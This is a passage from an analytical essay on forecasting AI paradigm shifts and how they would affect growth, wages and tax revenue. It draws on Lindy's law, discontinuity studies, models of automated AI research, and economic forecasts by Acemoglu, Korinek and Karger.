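Ord also points out that the people in this debate are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave 2028 as the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he saw only a 27 percent chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years away. In an interview with Wiblin in August 2026, he kept the same median but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

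Some disagreement comes from people using different definitions, which weakens it as an argument for a wide distribution. A forecaster can remove that part by fixing the definition first. A very wide distribution is also hard to prove wrong, which protects the forecaster more than it helps the client. Still, Ord's range is about as wide as Lindy's law would suggest. Nine years after the last shift, the law gives an 80 percent range of one to 81 more years. The evidence doesn't justify a much narrower range for the date of a paradigm shift.

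*Broad Timelines* is most persuasive on how to report such a forecast. When told that the median is four years away, most people hear "between three and five", and if that year passes without the event, they conclude that the forecaster was wrong. It would be more honest to describe Kokotajlo's distribution as saying that the event could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range.

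A finance ministry that needs a probability for the next shift could start with direct estimates of it. For the ten years to the end of 2036, Lindy's law gives a 53 percent chance of an advance like the transformer and a 38 percent chance of one like deep learning. Using the dates of both advances gives 38 or 62 percent, depending on the starting assumption, and the record since 1956 gives about 25 percent. A judgement of 40 percent is reasonable, and the ministry should publish the 25 to 62 percent range beside it.

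Forecasters also need to state the shape of the distribution. If it follows Lindy's law, a 40 percent chance of a shift by 2036 implies 25 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2041 and 75 percent by 2071. A constant hazard of about 5 percent a year also gives about 40 percent by 2036, but it implies 22 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2054. The choice of distribution barely affects the ministry's ten-year plan, but it matters for a power station that will run for 50 years.

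These numbers should be reported with four assumptions: what counts as a shift, which past events the forecaster counted, how likely the forecaster thought each rate of shifts was before counting them, and that the rate is constant. The last is the most doubtful, since AI research now uses far more people and computers than it did in 2017.

Forecasting a single year would hide how uncertain the timing is. In the version that follows Lindy's law, the most likely year for the next shift is 2027, because the hazard is highest at the start, but its probability is only about 6 percent. The median year is 2041, and the chance that the shift happens in that year is less than 2 percent.

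## Whether progress today changes the date of the next shift

The 40 percent chance of a shift by 2036 is not based on how well today's methods are doing. A forecaster who uses it alongside a trend forecast for current AI assumes that the two are independent, so that a stall in 2029 would not change the chance of a shift in 2031. This assumption is probably wrong, because AI may help find new methods, and companies may adopt them when the old ones stop producing gains. A new method could also be so much better that the old trend is no longer useful for forecasting.

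### Shifts that arrive when companies need them

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander argues that the date of the next shift hardly matters. As long as more computing power keeps producing better language models, the leading companies have little reason to risk money on an unproven method. He expects that if scaling stops working, the companies will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and progress will then resume from where it stopped. A trend line fitted today would therefore stay roughly accurate through the shift.

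Computer hardware is the best precedent. Computing power per dollar has grown steadily for six decades, while manufacturers moved from separate transistors to integrated circuits, changed the type of transistor and later its shape, and adopted a new kind of light for printing circuits. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the trend back through vacuum tubes and relays to mechanical calculators. Someone who extended the trend forward in 1970 would have forecast computing power per dollar well without foreseeing any of the later changes in technology.

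But chip makers had the help of a shared industry roadmap, which for years listed the coming obstacles, and candidate technologies for overcoming them, up to 15 years ahead. Nobody has such a list for continual learning. How smooth progress looks also depends on the measure. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook, the speed of a single processor rose by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003 but by only about 3.5 percent a year after 2015. Manufacturers kept computing power per dollar rising by putting many processors side by side, which suits neural networks but does little for a program whose steps must run in order. A new AI paradigm could likewise continue the trend in one kind of work but not in another.

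AI's history includes long pauses, which researchers now call AI winters. Funders in Britain and the United States cut their support in the 1970s after the field missed its promises, and the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. A 1986 paper had already popularised the standard way of training neural networks, which would succeed expert systems, but deep learning did not win the ImageNet contest until 2012. Alexander makes the fair reply that the missing ingredients were mostly data and computing power, and companies now have plenty of both. That reply works only if a good proposal already exists and runs on today's chips.

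More recent cases partly fit the argument. Neural translation was still improving quickly when the transformer arrived in 2017, so that shift did not follow a stall. Reasoning models look more like what Alexander describes, because they appeared when several developers were disappointed by the returns from larger pretraining runs. But Epoch AI found that the record score then rose almost twice as fast as before, rather than returning to its old rate.

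Even if Alexander is only partly right, the date of the next shift is linked to progress within today's methods. The link matters most for the gloomiest scenario, a long plateau in which today's methods stall by 2031 and no shift comes by 2036. Suppose the chance of a stall is 30 percent and the overall chance of a shift is 40 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of a plateau is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If a stall instead raises the chance of a shift to 65 percent, because companies search harder, the chance of a plateau falls to about 10 percent. To keep the overall chance of a shift at 40 percent, the chance of a shift if today's methods don't stall must then be about 29 percent.

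### Jumps in past technologies

If new methods usually continue the old trend, large jumps should be rare. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology, starting with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019). Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

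The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years it took. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was over 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. These jumps came from only ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb.

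The 32 percent is an upper bound, because the researchers were searching for discontinuities. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate search that found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those, or 8 percent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring how well a product served its purpose. The categories are small, but they suggest that economic value moves more smoothly than engineering records. The closest parallel to Alexander's argument is telecommunications, where a combined measure of capacity and distance never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1840 and 2015, although engineers replaced the underlying technology several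 times.

A jump below the ten-year threshold, such as AlexNet's, can still matter to a forecaster. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. At that pace, it would have reached AlexNet's 15.3 percent in 2015, about three years later than it did. That jump is small compared with those in bridges and pyramids, but three years of progress at AI's current pace would add about 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.

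Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reviews the ten large events and notices that a new technology often changes the rate of progress more than the level. The first of a new family of superconductors, discovered in 1986, was 26 years ahead of the existing trend in record temperatures, well short of a large jump. But within two years, related materials had raised the record from about 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero. The main study estimates that the record rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new family and 5.7 degrees a year after it. Reasoning models fit this pattern better than they fit either a smooth continuation or a sudden leap.

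### AI as a researcher

Progress today could also bring the next shift closer by adding to the research effort, meaning the useful work of people and AI systems together. How much closer depends on how the hazard rate responds to effort, which nobody has measured. The table starts from the constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year that matches the 40 percent estimate and shows the results under four assumptions.

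| How the hazard responds to research effort | Effort doubles every two years: shift by end of 2031 / 2036 | Effort doubles every year: shift by end of 2031 / 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 22% / 39% | 22% / 39% |
| Each doubling of effort brings the same chance | 22% / 39% | 39% / 63% |
| Rises with the square root of effort | 33% / 74% | 49% / 99% |
| Rises in proportion to effort | 49% / 99% | 89% / almost 100% |

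The proportional rule cannot be right for computing power. The computing used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, or roughly 260,000-fold since 2017. Under the rule, a hazard of only 0.01 percent a year in 2017 would now be 26 shifts a year. Discoveries must get harder as researchers make the easy ones. Alexander thinks growing fields usually just about keep up with this difficulty, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Under this second assumption, growth at the usual pace leaves the hazard unchanged, and only faster growth raises it. Alexander expects AI to provide that faster growth and therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next shift.

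There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though the size of the effect is disputed. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company thinks the second figure overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects later figures. By August, AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. The paper also cites METR's assessment that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models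 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Outsiders have trouble checking such numbers. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of an Anthropic risk report, noting that it is hard to get calibrated answers from staff surveys and finding that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) also tried to time developers with and without AI, but so many refused to work without it that the result probably understated the speedup. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting where automated research is heading.

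Automating a large share of research also may not necessarily speed it up much. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, models the speedup as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In the simplest case, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips grows about 2.5-fold a year regardless of how many AI researchers a company runs.

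Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask when this feedback would make progress accelerate without limit. A version with a single field of research shows the logic. Let the growth rate of a technology A be

c × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, λ is how much extra effort helps, β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and c is a constant. If AI does all the research, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, every tenfold improvement in the technology raises its growth rate by 26 percent. With λ at 0.4, every tenfold improvement lowers it by 21 percent. Small differences in two numbers that economists can barely estimate therefore separate an explosion from a slowdown.

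In the full model, better software can speed up chip research and vice versa, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research elsewhere produced infinite growth in the model within six years. Forethought's earlier qualitative piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, put the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold but points out that, once research is very fast, the time needed to build each new generation of AI limits the acceleration.

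None of this establishes when a paradigm shift will happen. In models of this type, research output is one continuous quantity, so a thousand refinements count the same as one breakthrough like the transformer, and the explosion could happen entirely within today's methods. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That could also happen within today's methods, because the successor could be another large transformer.

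### Refinement or new ideas

AI could make paradigm shifts rarer. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026), a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, argues that research systems optimised to work within existing frameworks may produce many incremental results while fewer people question the frameworks. He proposes a test in which an AI receives all the scientific data available up to 1905 and has to discover special relativity. The data already existed, but Einstein had to give up ideas about space and time that everyone else took for granted. Jeannot doubts that a system trained to recombine existing work could do that.

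Mathematical results from 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim. Jeannot's own essay describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. The list in Genewein and colleagues includes faster ways to multiply matrices and a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. These results contain new ideas by any ordinary standard. But in every case someone had already posed the question, and a proof or a test could show whether the answer was right. None of them replaced the questions that researchers in a field were asking, as relativity did in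 physics.

A new way of training AI is easier to find than relativity was, because researchers can check whether it lowers the error. It is still hard to find because some methods show their full advantage only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with computing power, so a small early test would have badly understated it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied relied on such tests, and a researcher who did the same could discard a method as important as the transformer.

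Anthropic has one measurement relevant to this kind of judgement. It identified 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models only the earlier work, and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test favours the AI because it uses only moments when the person had gone wrong, and it covers only the next step in a project, not which directions will matter over a decade. The improvement is still evidence that research judgement can be trained. Anthropic also accepts that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and bases its case for acceleration on the incremental work in between.

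For the next few years, AI will probably help more with testing and scaling new methods than with inventing them. It will also keep improving current methods, which gives companies less reason to switch. That effect could reverse, because faster improvement would also bring current methods to their limits sooner.

### A method that breaks the trend

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects a much sharper break. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in AI capability), Byrnes argues that the human cortex seems to learn language, mathematics and engineering with one fairly simple, general method that AI researchers have not yet found. Byrnes does not expect language models to develop into such a learner, because much of their ability comes from imitating human writing.

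Byrnes then argues that a brain-like method would seem unimportant until very late. A weak language model is useful because it repeats what people already know how to do. A system that has to work everything out for itself lacks that advantage, and by the time it can compete with language models it is close to outperforming people. Byrnes guessed that getting from the first version that looked relevant to superintelligence would take only about 0 to 30 person-years of research. The method would also need far less computing power than today's largest models.

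By Erdil's figures, if 10²⁴ operations are enough to train a system as capable as a person, 100,000 leading chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do it in seven hours. In practice it would take longer, because a learner that builds each skill on earlier ones must learn them in order and cannot split its education among 100,000 chips.

Critics can accept the example of the brain and still doubt that the shift will be fast. New technologies nearly always start out poor. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Memory and continual learning will probably also work badly at first. The brain's learning method may also be less simple than it looks, since evolution shaped the drives and instincts that direct it, and a person raised without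 other people's knowledge achieves very little. Any new method must also compete with language models, which have improved since June 2025, when they struggled with a day's programming. A method that arrives in 2027 will have to beat systems that prove famous conjectures.

Past jumps in technology give Byrnes some support. Aeroplanes became faster every year from 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. To anyone who watched only that record, steady progress looked like a sudden jump. The atomic bomb is an even closer match. It was thousands of times as powerful by weight as any earlier explosive, and by the time scientists understood that it was possible, it was already worth a huge investment.

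Tracking progress toward a threshold can also help predict a jump. Grace notes that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in how fast a weapon could cross an ocean, because a missile without power for most of its flight has to travel very fast to get that far. For AI, forecasters could track how quickly small experimental systems learn unfamiliar games or physical tasks without human examples, even while those systems are commercially useless. If they improve much faster than language models do on the same tasks, a break from current methods is becoming more likely.

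### From invention to full use

A shift affects the economy only once developers can build large systems with the new method and serve them to customers. Five years passed between the first transformer paper and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies would not have to repeat. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 14,000 times as much computing as training the larger of the original transformers in 2017, according to the two research papers. A company that found a better method in 2030 could scale it up by that much as soon as it was willing to divert chips from other work.

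Chips caused only part of the delay between 2017 and 2022. Developers also had to learn how to split training across thousands of chips, how much to increase model size and data, and how to tune a model with human feedback so that ordinary people could use it. AI systems that write code might shorten that work, though some of it consists of large experiments that take weeks to run. The process can be fast when a new method reuses almost everything from earlier ones, as reasoning models did. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 four months after o1 came out.

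A brain-like system might reuse less of today's infrastructure. Today a company serves thousands of customers at once from a single fixed set of parameters. If each customer's copy changed its own parameters as it learned on the job, the company would have to store and run the copies separately, which could make the service much more expensive even if training were cheap. A method that needed brain-like or analog chips would have to wait for new factories. A reasonable estimate of the delay is one to three years for a method that runs well on existing chips and five to ten years for one that does not, plus the time firms take to adopt it.

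### What to change in the forecast

If Alexander is right, a forecaster doesn't need to adjust the capability trend for a shift, and should only treat a stall and a shift as more likely to occur together. Automated research is a reason to expect the annual rate of shifts to rise. If the rate climbs steadily from 5 percent a year now to 10 percent a year by the end of 2036, the chance of a shift is 27 percent by 2031 and 53 percent by 2036. The evidence for that increase is suggestive but not strong, so a sensible forecast for 2036 is 46 percent, about halfway between 53 percent and the 39 percent that a constant 5 percent rate gives.

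Byrnes's argument bears on how capable AI becomes after a shift. If a shift happens, the chances are, as a judgement, 60 percent that capability keeps improving at roughly the old rate, 30 percent that it settles into a clearly different rate, and 10 percent that it jumps by several years of progress at once. The last figure is close to the 8 percent from past technologies and well below AI Impacts' upper bound of 32 percent. A forecaster who finds the brain a convincing guide should raise the 10 percent figure. They should also widen the range of dates, because a method that needs so little computing power could come from a small group that nobody is watching.

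The technical delay, by contrast, lowers the chance of a shift that counts towards a budget running to the end of 2036. If full use comes two years after invention, only shifts before the end of 2034 count, and the chance of one falls from 46 to 38 percent.

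## Forecasting the economy with and without a shift

A paradigm shift matters to a finance ministry only through its effect on output, wages and tax revenue. The ministry needs one forecast of the economy with only today's kind of AI and another with a new kind as well. The simplest starting point is a forecast in which AI does not improve at all.

### Holding technology fixed

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published the best-known forecast of this sort in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), after circulating it in 2024. He starts from Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one task raises economy-wide productivity by roughly the saving times the task's share of total spending. His estimate therefore depends on how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each.

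According to ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, language models could speed up about 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, weighted by pay. Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of the economy. In experiments, AI tools saved an average of 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily, while many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no agreed measure of success.

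GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP because companies would also invest more. CBO's allowance for AI, about 1 percent of output by 2036, is therefore close to a forecast with fixed technology. The 23 percent is the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. But even if companies used AI on every exposed task, the gain would be only 2.9 percent over the decade.

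Erdil accepts Acemoglu's figure as a fair estimate for what one could call "LLMs, but better". He objects that AI in ten years will do things today's AI cannot do at all, and that economists have made the mistake of overlooking new capabilities before. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that programmers would have to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning removed the need for such rules within a few years. Economists then began to call AI systems "prediction machines", because the systems of the mid-2010s mostly made predictions from labelled examples. Generative AI soon made that description too narrow. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

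Erdil's examples include only people who expected too little, not those who expected too much, as Herbert Simon did in 1965. The examples still show that a list of exposed tasks goes out of date quickly. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the related complaint that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but drops the most important channels before he calculates anything.

The best reply to both criticisms is that nobody can estimate the economic effect of an ability that does not exist. Each of Acemoglu's inputs comes from measurements, but for an AI that could learn a customer's business in six months, there are no experiments to average and no prices to compare with wages. That is a good reason to keep the calculation as a lower estimate, but not to use it as the central forecast, because leaving an unknown ability out of the sum treats its effect as zero.

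### Scenarios for more capable AI

Forecasters can instead assume a level of AI capability and work out its economic effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) does this for the United States up to the start of 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI.

Their model needs five inputs about AI. The first three are the share of people's tasks that AI affects, how often people use AI when they do those tasks, and the productivity gain each time they use it. The other two are how often AI does the work alone and how many new tasks for people appear for every task it takes over. Two more inputs describe how hard it is for displaced office workers to change occupation and how quickly other employers create jobs.

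To a first approximation, the rise in TFP is

0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of tasks affected, d is the share of instances done with AI, and a is the gain per instance in logarithms. In the middle scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent. It is essentially Acemoglu's formula with larger inputs.

| | Share of tasks affected | Share of instances done with AI | Gain per instance, times labour's share | Rise in TFP |
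|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology held fixed, after ten years | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Modest change, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 18% | 0.7% |
| Substantial change, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Extreme change, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 48% | 13.4% |

The first-order gain in the extreme scenario is 20 times as large as in the modest one. Each of the three inputs accounts for about a third of this difference on a logarithmic scale, so adoption matters about as much as the range of tasks AI can do.

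The same formula gives a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of tasks and that people use it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. With their range of gains per instance, the formula implies that AI had already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent, roughly half of what Acemoglu expected over a decade. This comparison is only suggestive, because the gain per instance is partly an assumption and the 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude.

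Growth stays limited in the model because tasks complement each other. A hospital that gets its paperwork done for almost nothing still needs nurses, and it needs only so much paperwork. Korinek and colleagues represent this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the price of reviewing a contract halves, companies buy about 41 percent more reviews but spend 29 percent less on them in total. Spending moves towards tasks that AI has not made cheaper, so further savings on contract reviews matter less and less.

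This limits the gains. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of people's tasks, and those tasks account for 18 percent of all spending. Even if that work were free, the other 82 percent would cost as much as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, productivity could then rise by at most about 49 percent (a factor of 1/0.82²).

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because automation moves work from people, whose number is fixed, to machines, which companies can keep buying. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

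| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in office and professional work, compared with no AI | 0% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in all other work, compared with no AI | 0% | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
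| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, shown in the last row, labour gets 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger, so total labour income is almost the same as without AI. A government that depends mainly on taxing wages would collect little of the extra output unless it changed its taxes.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030. Research speeds up very little in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because ideas accumulate slowly and the model has no feedback from better research to better AI. To represent AI that improves itself, a forecaster has to enter a larger gain per task by hand. Anthropic's *What will our economic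 future look like?*, a guide to the model, acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require such AI. Some economists who reviewed the work thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

If a new method takes two years to reach full use, it must appear by the start of 2028 to affect output in 2030. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of that is only about 5 percent. Nearly all of the range from 1.6 to 32 percent therefore comes from uncertainty about today's methods and how companies use them.

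### What economists expect from capable AI

Economists asked to assume very capable AI expect much smaller effects than those in the extreme scenario. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it.

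Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

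The respondents then forecast growth with no assumption about AI, and again for each of the three scenarios. The table compares their forecasts with no assumption to those for the rapid scenario.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, no assumption | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, no assumption | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
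| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, growth from 2025 to 2029 averages about 2.3 percent in the modest scenario, 3.6 percent in the substantial one and 7.6 percent in the extreme one. Economists who assumed that AI would outperform people at most tasks, including physical ones, therefore forecast slightly less growth than this model produces when AI does 12 percent of tasks and there are no advanced robots.

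Economists explained this mainly by slow adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity, and also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. But slow adoption is only part of the explanation. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of working hours by 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The median forecast for TFP growth was about one percentage point a year above its recent rate. Together, these forecasts imply that AI makes an hour of work about 50 percent more productive, which is within the range that Korinek and colleagues take from trials of today's tools. This calculation is rough because it combines answers to separate questions, but it suggests that many economists accepted the description of far better AI and still expected it to add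 about as much to each hour of work as current AI does. That is close to the error Erdil describes.

A simpler reason could also be that respondents relied too heavily on historical data, as Karger and colleagues suspect. The survey displayed that data prominently beside the questions.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this reading, optimists and sceptics mostly accept the same economic logic but make different assumptions about how fast AI will improve.

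Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. Some of the variance comes from not knowing which of the AI scenarios will happen. The rest would remain even if everyone knew. Each part then divides into the uncertainty that individual economists report and the disagreement among them. For growth in 2025–29, the results were:

| Share of total variance | Uncertainty of individual economists | Disagreement among economists |
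|---|---|---|
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Disagreement about growth within a scenario was about 50 times as large as disagreement from different views of AI progress. The result for 2045–49 was nearly the same. Disagreeing with Cunningham, Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

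The conclusion is probably right for the people they surveyed, but the numbers make it look stronger than it is. Growth within a scenario also depends on recessions, immigration and trade policy, so some of the 16.1 percent is unrelated to AI. Karger and colleagues also combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, which hides a large disagreement about which of the two is more likely. But growth differed by only about 0.6 points between those scenarios, so that disagreement probably explains no more than about two of the 16 points. They also acknowledge that two people could read the same description and imagine quite different AI.

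The small effect of the scenarios also follows from the economists' forecasts. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expected it to add about one point to growth. Uncertainty about whether it will happen therefore contributes about 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, to a total variance of 2.2. If they had expected 7.6 percent growth under rapid progress, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the same uncertainty would have accounted for about 60 percent of the variance. A forecaster can therefore use the survey to show that AI progress hardly matters only after accepting that its effects are small.

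Cunningham and Karger may both be right, because they compared different groups. Published forecasts come from people who chose their own assumptions, which range from Acemoglu's fixed technology to AI that can do any job. The survey gave everyone the same assumptions and reached few people with extreme views. A February 2026 survey of another expert panel gives Karger and colleagues some support, because its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

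Knowing for certain which scenario will happen would reduce the standard deviation of the economists' growth forecasts by less than 3 percent. This is only weak evidence that a finance ministry would gain little from knowing the date of the next shift, because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not how it works. Today's methods might produce the rapid scenario without any shift, and a shift in 2029 might still leave AI at the moderate level in 2030. The forecasts for the 2040s also include whatever each respondent expects to be invented after 2030. To learn how much a shift matters, researchers would have to ask for growth forecasts with and without one by a stated year, while keeping capability in 2030 the same.

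### Adoption and bottlenecks

The most ambitious growth forecasts come from people close to the AI industry. OODA Loop's brief *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists several. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30 percent or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to prepare for an economy that doubles in a year.

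Because tasks are complements, we can estimate how much work AI would have to take over to reach the lowest of these. An economy that grows 10 percent a year for ten years ends up 2.1 times as large as one that grows 2 percent. To produce that difference, AI would have to take over about 46 percent of all work in the economy, measured by cost, if it does the work at a tenth of the old cost and companies do not add capital. That is more than all office and professional work, which makes up 37 percent. If investment responds as strongly as it does in the extreme scenario, about 23 percent would be enough, or roughly 60 percent of office and professional work. Double-digit growth for a decade is therefore possible without robots, but only if companies hand over most of their office and professional work to AI within ten years and find the capital to do it.

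AI adoption has started slowly. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Most used it for only a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI is being used for 10 percent of its possible uses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to reorganise its records, decide who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulator, and a better model does little to shorten most of those steps.

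Physical work is another bottleneck, even in research. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much output could rise if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where someone still has to run the experiments. If researchers widely adopted current AI, output could double in some fields.

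Economic data do not yet show how large AI's effects will be. According to EconoTimes, the economist Jason Furman finds that spending on data centres and rising share prices have clearly supported demand. He also sees early signs that AI is making the economy slightly more productive, but calls that evidence debatable.

### Explosive growth

Some economists expect these bottlenecks to give way once AI can do nearly everything people do. Until now, investment could multiply machines but not workers. If companies can buy AI that replaces workers, they can spend their profits on more of it, and the extra output pays for still more. In the simplest version of this argument, the economy's growth rate is

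s × (Y/K) − δ

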